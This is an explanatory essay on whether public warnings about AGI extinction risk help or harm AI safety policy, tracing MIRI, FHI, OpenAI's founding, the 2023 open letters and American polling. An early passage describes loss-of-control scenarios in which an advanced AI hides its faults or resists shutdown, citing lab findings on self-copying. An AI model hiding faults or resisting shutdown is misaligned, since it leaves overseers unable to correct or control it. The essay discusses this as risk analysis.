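# Whether warning the public about AGI helps or harms AI safety

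## How a public warning could help or harm, and how to tell

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Some people who study AI think AGI or superintelligence poses such a risk and want to tell the public so plainly. Others share the fear but think a public campaign would make matters worse.

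The fear centres on loss of control, a term *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses for scenarios in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Developers train an AI system by adjusting it over many rounds until its output scores well on some measure, rather than writing rules for its behaviour. The measure can fail to capture what the developers want, and the system can learn the wrong lesson even from a good measure. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

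With a weak system this is a nuisance, because an engineer sees the fault and retrains it. Researchers who expect loss of control are thinking of a system that plans better than its overseers. Such a system might hide its faults or resist shutdown even though nobody designed it to, because almost any goal is easier to reach if it keeps running. People could also lose control without any resistance from the system, if firms and governments hand over one decision after another until nobody can take them back. The *Consensus* counts both as loss of control. It treats laboratory findings on self-copying and resistance to shutdown as evidence about component capabilities, but not as enough to show that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

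Researchers disagree about how likely any of this is. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites Grace and colleagues, who surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in 2024. More than half put the chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 10% or higher. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio now campaign about the danger, while LeCun says he is not worried. People who think the worry is overblown often call those who hold it "doomers".

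### The strategic question

An extinction message is a public message whose main claim is that AI could kill everyone or take control from humanity. Does an extinction message make safer policy (laws, treaties and other binding rules that lower the chance of catastrophe) more likely than saying less would, or than speaking only to experts and officials? Saying that warnings "work" means little without naming the alternative, because a warning could do better than silence but worse than private meetings.

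For most of its history, the AI safety field planned to work through private meetings. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes how the community deliberately kept the public out, partly because its members feared that attention would start a race to superintelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on persuading elite institutions that the risk was serious, and that advocates are now turning to social video.

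*Should AI safety be a mass movement?* makes the case for lobbying officials privately instead of warning the public. A small audience makes it easier to keep the issue from becoming partisan. Most people find it hard to care about a danger that seems remote and strange, and lobbying is quicker than persuading an electorate, which matters if AGI is close. Officials already handle biological weapons and asteroid impacts without popular demand. The essay also considers the reply that advocates have lobbied officials for years and have not made enough progress. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever organised constituencies turn up will shape the result.

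Alfour (2026), who devised a lobbying plan for the campaign group ControlAI, thinks most laypeople and policymakers have simply never heard of extinction risk from AI. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, he argues that the field's think tanks behave as if people had heard of it and needed persuading. His explanation can be tested. If ignorance is the obstacle, hearing about the risk should change the views of people new to the idea a good deal, and change little for people who already know it.

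### How a warning could help

The longest route by which a public warning could affect AI safety starts with the people who hear it and ends with legislators. It involves five successive outcomes that commentators often confuse, and a warning can achieve one without achieving the next.

| Outcome | What changes | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | People think AI could cause extinction or escape human control | The probability they give, or the share who call the risk real |
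| Policy support | People favour a stated measure when a pollster asks about it | The share who back a licence for the most powerful models |
| Salience | AI rises among the issues that matter to people, or to their vote | Its place when voters list their main concerns |
| Action, or mobilisation | People sign, protest, donate or contact a representative | Signatures, turnout, calls to legislators' offices |
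| Law | A government adopts a binding rule | The text, the votes, the reasons that members gave |

People who believe that AI might kill everyone can still oppose a pause because they think China would not pause, and people who favour strict rules can go until election day without thinking about AI again. In a 2025 Seismic poll cited by Transformer, existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. At most a couple of hundred people came to a rally against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. A poll showing a large majority for regulation therefore confirms only that people support the policy, not that they give AI priority or will act on their views. To confirm that a warning had those further effects, researchers would have to find that people who heard it ranked AI higher among their concerns, or took some action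 more often, than similar people who did not hear it.

Whether public action leads to law depends on how legislators interpret it. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that legislators care little about the few thousand votes inside a movement, but treat it as a sign of a much wider public mood that could help them at the next election. Evidence that action leads to law has to come from the legislators, either from positions they changed after constituents called or from reasons they gave at the time.

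A public warning could also help without changing many ordinary minds, by making it safer for insiders who already agree to say so. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the danger for decades. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he recalls a dinner where the other guests raised a modest worry with an elected official, that future AI might help Iran build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years. Several members of Congress had privately praised Soares's forthcoming book, but none would endorse it publicly.

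Soares concludes that advocates should say what they believe without embarrassment, because listeners notice a speaker's shame and treat the idea accordingly. His evidence is mostly anecdotes from people who agreed to have dinner or read a manuscript, and he reports the objection that politicians tell supporters what they want to hear. Finding an official or company employee who spoke out after a public warning, and would otherwise have kept quiet, would confirm that a warning can lead others to speak out.

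### How a warning could do harm

The simplest way a warning can fail is that people dismiss it. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings can also advertise the technology's power. Alexander lists two more suspicions, that companies want to draw attention away from nearer harms and that they want "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only a few large firms can satisfy. He answers that researchers with no company ties are just as worried, and that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in technology.

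That is a good answer to whether the suspicions are true. But even a false suspicion can make people dismiss a warning, and it probably hurts a chief executive's warning more than a retired professor's. Studies need to test whether people trust the warning less because of who gives it, and end up less willing to support safety rules than if they had heard nothing.

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of extinction draws concern away from harms AI already does. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse pushes data centres and AI weapons, among other things, out of view. Researchers can test the hypothesis on individuals by checking whether people who read an extinction message then care less about present harms than people who did not. Newspapers and legislatures can also take up only so many issues,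 and a survey of individuals would not show whether extinction had crowded out present harms there.

A warning could also recruit more developers, because saying that AI could overpower humanity implies that it could be the most powerful technology ever built. Transformer reports that *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller on the danger by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Similarly, a government official who grasps AI's power but misses the danger may decide that the country has to build it before China does. To show that a warning did this kind of harm, we would need evidence that a founder, investor or government acted because of it. We would also need evidence, which is far harder to establish, that nobody else would have built much the same thing at about the same time.

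"Backlash" can mean either of two things. In a boomerang effect, people who hear the message become less worried, or less willing to support rules, than they would have been without it. In counter-mobilisation, opponents organise, spend or lobby in response to a campaign, which can happen without changing any hearer's opinion. A campaign could therefore persuade most of its audience and still lose in the legislature. A randomised experiment comparing people who hear the message with people who don't can detect a boomerang effect. Detecting counter-mobilisation requires evidence of when opponents acted, what they donated and what motives they stated. Leading the Future, a network of political spending groups backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million. An industry with this much at stake might have spent the money against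 any regulation, so we can't tell from the sum alone how much of it was a response to extinction warnings.

Polarisation is a widening gap between the views of opposing parties' supporters. A public warning could cause it directly, if the message appeals to one party's voters and puts off the other's, or later, when a trusted politician takes a side and supporters follow. The evidence would be a gap that opens after the warning and is wider where people heard more of it. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* concedes that AI has already become a partisan issue without much help from safety advocates, which weakens the case for blaming them.

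Leicht has a different worry, that public campaigning by safety groups could backfire politically. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to strike down a proposed ban on state AI laws, which he attributes to public opposition that legislators believed was genuine. He argues that if safety groups had visibly organized that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured. He also expects other causes, such as general hostility to technology companies, to take over any broad movement. Research on the radical flank effect, the influence of a movement's radical wing on support for its moderates, suggests that loud activists can help, but only if the public sees radicals and moderates as clearly separate. Leicht doubts the public would see them that way in AI safety, where the same donors may fund both. He reports that administration officials already dismiss much of the input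 they can trace to the field's major funders. But that input comes from expert lobbying, and legislators may treat calls from voters differently.

Warnings can also lose credibility if the danger doesn't come soon. Suppose people hear that extinction may be near, but five years later they have seen only useful products and some ordinary harms. Officials who staked their reputations on the warning would look foolish, perhaps just as the real danger begins. However, AI may advance so visibly in those years that few people will think the warning silly. This harm also depends on audiences remembering the failed prediction and holding it against the next one, which still needs to be confirmed.

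The last way a public warning could do harm is by causing despair or violence. People who conclude that nothing can be done may do nothing, and researchers could test this by checking whether the people most frightened by a message are less willing to act. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, Transformer reports, had written about existential risk from AI and posted in the online forum of the protest group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. To count the attack against public warnings, one would have to show that warnings motivated it and that it reduced support for safety policy. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people a better outlet, and notes that decades of climate activism did not lead to the violence against oil executives that one might have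 expected.

### What a survey experiment can show

Researchers can test several of these links with a survey experiment, which shows different messages to randomly assigned groups and compares their answers. In an invented example, a researcher randomly assigns 2,000 adults to two groups of 1,000. One group reads a neutral text about AI, and the other reads a warning that AI could cause human extinction. The researcher then asks everyone whether the government should have to approve the most powerful AI systems before release. In the neutral group 60% say yes, compared with 65% in the warned group.

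Because chance alone decided who read what, the two groups should be alike in age, party, temperament and everything else, apart from accidents of the draw. So the 5-point difference is due either to the message or to those accidents. The margin of error shows how large the accidents could plausibly be:

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000) ≈ 0.042, or 4.2 points

The effect therefore plausibly lies between 0.8 and 9.2 points, so it is probably real but could be tiny. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the group size, so reducing it to 2 points would take about 4,500 people in each group. Small studies that report "no effect" have often been too small to detect one. A researcher who tests twenty useless messages against this standard should also expect about one of them to look effective, or harmful, by luck.

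The comparison text also affects what the experiment can show. Comparing the warning with a neutral passage tests whether the warning is better than saying nothing. Testing whether it is better than a message about jobs requires having some participants read about jobs.

The experiment cannot show whether the 5-point gain lasts, because people answered minutes after reading. Researchers can survey them again a month later, though many studies do not. Outside the survey, an opponent would reply, perhaps with an advertisement about losing to China, and the gain might vanish. Testing a third group that reads both messages would give some idea of whether it would. Participants also read the text because the survey put it in front of them, while most people scroll past. Nor are the participants legislators, and a senator who learns that support rose from 60% to 65% may do nothing because a majority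 was already in favour.

### Before-and-after polls and single cases

A before-and-after poll measures opinion once before the warning and once after it. Suppose support for the same rule was 60% in April and 65% in July, with a widely reported open letter in May. The numbers match those of the experiment, but the inference is weaker because the poll can't separate the letter's effect from that of other events. In those three months, a company may have released a startling new product, or a large employer may have blamed AI for layoffs. Support may also have been rising since January anyway. A series of earlier polls would reveal such a trend, and polling a comparable region that the campaign never reached would help more.

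Polling people before and after a single event shortens the gap between polls, so other news has less time to affect their answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did this with a talk and discussion at Harvard. But people who go to a talk on AI risk are unlike the general public, and some may give the answer they think the organisers want. The design's advantage over a survey experiment is that it measures responses to a real event that people chose to attend.

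Evidence about how warnings affect legislation usually comes from individual cases and people's accounts of them, because there is rarely an experiment or a useful poll. Both sides can draw support from the same case, as they did with SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had urged its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. A friend who helped write the bill took the veto as proof that this advice was wrong, since even the mild version had been slightly too controversial. Soares noted that national politicians discussed regulation in terms of competing with China and protecting established firms, and took this as proof that the extinction message had never reached them. He admits in the MIRI essay that the episode could not settle the disagreement, because each of them could fit it to their existing view. When Soares's book received strong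 endorsements the following year, the friend was surprised, but pointed out that even if plain speech worked in 2025, it might have failed in 2023.

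## The first warnings and the founding of OpenAI, 2000 to 2016

The first organisation devoted to the dangers of AGI originally tried to create it. In 2000, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute, which was renamed MIRI in 2013. According to MIRI's 2024 account of its history, the founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. According to a note in *The Plan to Singularity*, they expected a private research team to design a "seed AI", a program that could improve itself. When Yudkowsky looked into how to keep such a system friendly, he decided that the assumption about morality was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of making AI safe.

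The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the second early organisation, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at Oxford in 2005. Its researchers studied many threats to humanity and began to make AI a main subject around 2011.

### Why they spoke to researchers and donors first

Yudkowsky (2008) made the fullest early argument for addressing a small audience, in a chapter for the academic collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He compared "majoritarian" strategies, which need a political movement strong enough to win over public policy, with "local" strategies, which a small group can carry out if it has enough talent and money. He thought local strategies were usually more plausible, because a movement takes years of enormous effort and its success depends partly on luck and on the public's existing willingness to listen. He added that history books make movements look easier than they are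 because they concentrate on the few that had an effect.

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) followed this reasoning. Staff were to look for researchers at universities, mathematics olympiads and programming contests, and to cultivate LessWrong, an online forum about clear reasoning, as a source of talent and money. The institute also spoke to the public in order to find supporters, researchers and donors. Its yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, drew about 1,000 people and national press coverage, and the plan called for "targeted interactions with the public" through outlets such as National Public Radio. The plan did not include lobbying governments.

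The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* described twelve years spent largely on movement-building and announced a turn to research. The institute, renamed MIRI, then gave two reasons for cutting public outreach (MIRI, 2013). It was unclear whether more outreach would achieve much, and FHI and a new centre at Cambridge could do it better because they had the prestige of their universities. MIRI chose mathematics partly because mathematicians could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing its worries. For example, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, commented on a draft result within hours of its appearing online. The technical work would be urgent if, as one speaker said in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the easiest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of existing methods, very different from what a designer concerned with safety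 would build.

MIRI's *2013 in Review* reports few results from its remaining direct outreach. Talks at universities and technology companies drew between 15 and 40 people each, and MIRI found no specific sign that they had done any good beyond keeping existing supporters in touch. Two events to which staff invited major journalists produced no major story. MIRI blamed "inferential distance", the number of unfamiliar ideas a listener has to accept before the conclusion makes sense. Less direct methods did better. People who began donating or doing useful research had most often come across MIRI or its circle through a Harry Potter story that Yudkowsky had written to teach reasoning.

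These results are about recruiting. MIRI judged its outreach by donations and research, and did not measure whether audiences became more worried or more willing to support a law. It had some evidence that general talks were a poor way to find mathematicians, but almost none about whether a public warning could change policy. Its stated reasons were also practical. The fear of starting a race does not appear in the 2011 plan or either of the 2013 posts, though the news site Transformer later gave it as one of the community's motives for keeping the public out.

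FHI was less wary of the public. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), a former member who warns that his account is not unbiased, recalls that its members wanted to reach the public, policymakers, entrepreneurs and particular research fields. For its first few years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and they felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work. They got press coverage easily, including British tabloid headlines about Oxford "boffins" and the end of the species. They often worried about having too much coverage, since it took up time and could lead to "cascades of misunderstanding".

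### The warnings become public

In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest. That chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), in which he argued that high intelligence does not guarantee good aims, and that systems with very different aims could behave dangerously in similar ways unless their designers prevented it. MIRI had expected to help promote the book and counted this as "outreach to researchers" because it was a scholarly monograph, but the book became a New York Times bestseller.

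Famous people then warned the public that AI could cause human extinction, or came close to saying so. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was like summoning a demon. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

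The letter that followed was much milder. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded the year before, held a private conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people who worried about AI, including FHI staff. It then published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" while avoiding "pitfalls". The letter did not mention extinction. Thousands of people signed it, including leading AI researchers, Hawking and Musk. Musk gave FLI $10 million for research, and in July FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. According to Sandberg, FHI's researchers received $1.8 million in that first round.

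The extinction message explains only part of this. Researchers had signed a letter that almost nobody in their field could object to. Most of the money came from one man, who gave it out of fear. His public warnings may have brought the subject to researchers' attention, but they may also have made a sober letter more attractive to people who disliked his talk of demons.

Many people disliked the warnings. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its 2015 "Luddite Award", a mock prize for opponents of technology, to "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called Elon Musk's fears "hysterical" and thought AI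 disaster much less likely than disasters from disease or violence.

Despite the mockery, FHI's funding rose substantially after the success of *Superintelligence*, according to Sandberg. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, whereas FHI's original backer had provided £1.3 million over the six years to 2012. FHI's researchers responded to sceptics in the AI field by publishing at AI conferences, which helped to make technical safety research respectable. Nobody counted how many researchers, if any, stayed away because of the ridicule.

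### From fear of AGI to a new laboratory

The strongest early evidence that warnings do harm concerns OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book. In a second post he called on governments to regulate the technology.

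Three months later, in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, Altman proposed building it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the email, in which Altman said he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. If it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build AGI, the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, and said the project would support all regulation.

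In June he wrote that safety should be a "first-class requirement". He also had a letter calling for regulation, but advised waiting to release it until the laboratory was running, when he expected more people to back it. Musk agreed. Both men feared AGI, and at least one of them had already called for regulation in public, but they put starting the laboratory ahead of campaigning for rules.

Private emails are better evidence of motive than a press release, but Altman was using his to ask for help from a rich man who had compared AI to nuclear weapons, which gave him a reason to dwell on the danger. His earlier blog posts make it more likely that he meant what he wrote. The founders also took some precautions. In November 2015, Altman planned bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity (OpenAI, 2024).

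But the emails mostly express fear about who would control AGI. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," Musk wrote in February 2016, objecting to what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two of his co-founders said he worried that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. When a journalist's office asked about Zuckerberg's criticism, Musk answered that no single firm or individual should control AI and that many people should share its power. "That is why we created OpenAI," he wrote. A rival laboratory is an understandable response to the fear that one firm or person will control AGI, but an odd response to the fear that nobody will be able to. A second developer does not make the technology easier to control, and may leave both with less time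 for safety.

In January 2016, an unnamed correspondent similarly warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to give its research away could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, replied that the laboratory should become less open as it got closer to AGI, but he thought sharing everything was the right recruitment strategy for the time being. By July 2017 he was listing what OpenAI needed to be "in the business of building safe AGI". His first item was to have the best AI results each year, and his second was to expand from 600 specialised chips to 5,000.

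In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", had interested many people in it, had helped DeepMind get funded and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reproduced the tweet, interpreted it as a jab at a man who had been accusing Altman of endangering humanity, which is a reason to doubt that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else. The claim about DeepMind has some support. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also credits Yudkowsky with a role in introducing DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Yudkowsky has called the launch of OpenAI a disaster for humanity's chances of survival.

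### Would someone have built it anyway?

Fear of AGI clearly helped to start OpenAI. Whether it also brought dangerous AI any closer is less clear.

The job market of the time suggests that most of OpenAI's researchers would have worked on AI without it, probably at the large companies. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, listed what competitors were paying. One researcher at Google received $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year, one at Facebook received $800,000, and a third had a verbal offer from Facebook of about $1.25 million. OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000 plus some stock. Musk and Zuckerberg were bidding for the same people, although Musk was terrified of the danger from AI and Zuckerberg thought it far-fetched.

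OpenAI itself needed donors who would accept no financial return and something to offer researchers that made up for lower pay. Musk joined partly because he feared DeepMind, and recruits could believe they were on the side of humanity. OpenAI (2024) disclosed in March of that year that its non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total is far below the $1 billion commitment Musk had wanted to announce, but it is nearly twenty times FLI's first round of safety grants. Some of OpenAI's money also paid for safety research, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate spending on building AGI from spending on safety. Still, fear of AGI seems to have drawn more money into building it, at least at first, than into the grants meant to make it safe.

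Defenders of the early warnings reply that somebody was going to build AGI, and that it is better for people who have at least thought about the danger to lead the work than a bank or an advertising company that has not. They may be right, but they assume, as Altman did in his email, that nobody could stop the technology. They also assume that the founders would stay concerned about the danger once they faced competition, and Sutskever's 2017 list is a reason to doubt that.

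How the early warnings reached DeepMind's founders matters for whether to warn the public now. DeepMind was founded in 2010, before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published and before Musk or Hawking had warned about AI. Its founders met their funder through an introduction. By one account, co-founder Shane Legg first took an interest in AGI because of a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, when he was still urging people to build it faster. In January 2011, Hassabis spoke at an FHI conference where the organisers passed round an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. All of this happened inside the small technical and wealthy circle that MIRI and FHI had chosen to address. DeepMind then became the rival that frightened Musk into backing OpenAI.

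OpenAI's origins are more mixed, because Altman and Musk had both read a bestseller that anybody could buy. But they planned the laboratory in private emails, and could found it because they had money and knew the right engineers. Ordinary readers could not have founded a competitor to Google. If warnings recruit developers, speaking only to technologists and investors does not solve the problem, because they are the people best able to respond by building AGI. OpenAI's history is therefore a weaker argument against warning the general public than people often think, and a better argument against telling ambitious people that AGI will be immensely powerful and that nobody can stop it. MIRI has since drawn a similar lesson about audiences and moved from technical research to what MIRI (2025) calls "raising an alarm".

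The same warnings also built up a research field. FHI grew to around 40 staff before the pandemic. In 2017 it started an AI governance programme, which later became an independent organisation. FHI researchers also spoke to the British and European parliaments. Sandberg acknowledges that other groups did much of the work of building the field, and nobody has shown that the field's research has made up for any time that may have been lost because of OpenAI's founding. By 2016 the warnings had led to funding, researchers and a new company, but not to any binding law on AGI.

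### What Americans thought in 2018

In January 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of FHI's governance programme published the first large survey of American opinion on these questions, based on interviews with 2,000 adults the previous year. On average, respondents put the likelihood of harmful consequences from AI at 45%, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest of 15 global risks. They also expected AI's harms to be less severe than those of any other risk except a failure to address climate change.

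Yet 82% agreed that AI and robots need careful management. Respondents were also less keen on "high-level machine intelligence" than on AI in general, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The term meant machines better than the typical person at almost all economically useful tasks. When asked what such machines would do to humanity, 12% chose "extremely bad", an option that included possible extinction.

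So a large majority already wanted caution, though few people ranked AI among the serious dangers. When respondents rated 13 problems in governing AI, they thought data privacy the most important and the failure of critical AI systems the least. Experience in computer science or programming predicted support for developing AI more strongly than age, party, sex or income did, which suggests that the early organisations had sought allies among the people most enthusiastic about the technology. Without a comparable survey from before 2014, we cannot tell how much Bostrom, Hawking and Musk had changed public opinion, but the survey does measure opinion before ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023.

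## The open letters of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Over the next eleven weeks, people who feared AGI published three warnings. The warnings differed greatly in what they asked for and who was willing to sign them.

### The request for a pause

On 29 March the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had organised the mild letter of 2015, published a much stronger one. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to include all the main developers, and outsiders had to be able to verify it. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter also called for lasting measures,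 including a regulator for AI, tracking of large computing clusters and legal liability for harm. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that FLI was not asking for a ban on AI research in general or on products already on sale.

The signers asked whether people should build nonhuman minds that might "outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether to risk losing control of civilisation, though they did not use the word "extinction". They put these questions next to others about propaganda and jobs. That mixture probably widened the letter's appeal, but it also means that nobody can say which fear was responsible for whatever the letter achieved.

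Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signers on the first day, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio signed too, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The total eventually passed 31,000. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that a few early signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and that FLI began to verify new signers.

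No major laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. In April Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter, so this was hardly a concession to it. When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for regulation instead. The successes it claimed for the letter were in drawing attention, which is easier to get than a pause. *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (FLI, 2023) credited the letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". FLI's Aguirre (2024) likewise wrote in *The Pause Letter* that it had sparked a global debate.

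### "Literally everyone on Earth will die"

In an article for TIME, also published on 29 March, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he had not signed the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, everyone would die.

He therefore asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He wrote that they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement and even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes, and within days he explained that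 he meant conventional ones, and that governments should accept the risk of nuclear retaliation. He also wrote that he did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

The article came up at a White House press briefing within a day. On 30 March a reporter asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the pause letter's signers wanted. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she answered that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, released the previous October, already addressed a number of the letter's points, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way. The reporter then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction and asked whether she agreed that it "does not sound good". She and others in the room laughed. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked. She mentioned the comprehensive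 process again and thanked him for the drama.

This exchange is the clearest example from 2023 of officials and journalists treating an extinction warning as a joke, although some of the laughter was at the reporter's delivery. Jean-Pierre gave a polite, noncommittal answer about the six-month pause before anybody mentioned Yudkowsky, and much the same answer afterwards. Neither the call for a pause nor his more extreme warning led to any policy that day. The exchange therefore gives no sign of a radical flank effect, in which Yudkowsky's article about airstrikes would have made the pause look moderate.

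### One sentence from the people building it

The third warning came on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco. Its single sentence stated that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Microsoft executives signed, but no Meta leaders did. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 names.

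CAIS kept the statement short on purpose. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote that people could find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to "open up discussion". *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement of the release, described the aim as moving existential risk further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas people can raise in politics without seeming absurd.

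The one-sentence statement proposed no particular policy, so a signer could favour a treaty, a licensing agency or just a few more research grants. That is presumably why three rival chief executives could agree on it, and it is also why nobody could accuse them of breaking their word when they went on training larger models. Still, it let insiders speak much more openly than anything before it. Thousands of researchers had signed a letter in 2015 that avoided the subject of extinction, but the 2023 statement mentioned extinction explicitly, and some of the most cited scientists in the field signed it. Many signers had already spoken up on their own. Hinton had left Google at the start of May so that he could talk freely about the danger, and Altman had blogged about it in 2015. The statement brought such people together, but there is little evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

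### What Americans thought that spring

Before any of these warnings appeared, most Americans already wanted AI regulated. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, cite a Harris-MITRE poll from November 2022 in which 82% supported government regulation. Their think tank, Rethink Priorities, ran its own polls in April 2023 and on 2 and 3 June, just after the extinction statement. Each poll surveyed about 2,400 people online, and the researchers adjusted the results to match the adult population.

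| Poll, 2023 | Question put to American adults | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, January | Should a federal agency regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs? | 55% for, 41% against |
| YouGov, spring | Do you support a pause on some kinds of AI development? (three wordings) | 58–61% for, 19–23% against |
| Rethink Priorities, April | The same, after a note that "some" technology leaders had signed a letter for it and others disagreed | 51% for, 25% against |
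| Rethink Priorities, April | Should a federal agency regulate AI, as the FDA does drugs? | 70% yes, 21% no |
| Rethink Priorities, April | How much do you worry, in daily life, about AI's negative effects on you and society? | 72% little or not at all |
| Rethink Priorities, June | Do you agree with the extinction statement? (shown in full) | 59% agree, 26% disagree |
| Rethink Priorities, June | How much do you worry, in daily life, about AI's negative effects? | 68% little or not at all |

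The FDA question is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of the March warnings, and support on it was 15 points higher in April than in January. The increase can't safely be credited to the letters, because two pollsters used different samples and slightly different questions, and GPT-4 came out between the polls. Wording alone could change answers considerably. Monmouth, which described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", found that only 9% expected it to do more good than harm, compared with 48% in Elsey and Moss's poll, which didn't use that description.

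The question about worry is a better comparison, since Rethink Priorities asked it in both polls. Between the two polls, Hinton resigned, Altman testified before the Senate and CAIS published its statement. Despite these front-page warnings, how much people worried from day to day barely changed. Rethink Priorities calculated that a randomly chosen June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50% would mean no change. A slower effect remains possible, since many people may not have heard of the statement within three days.

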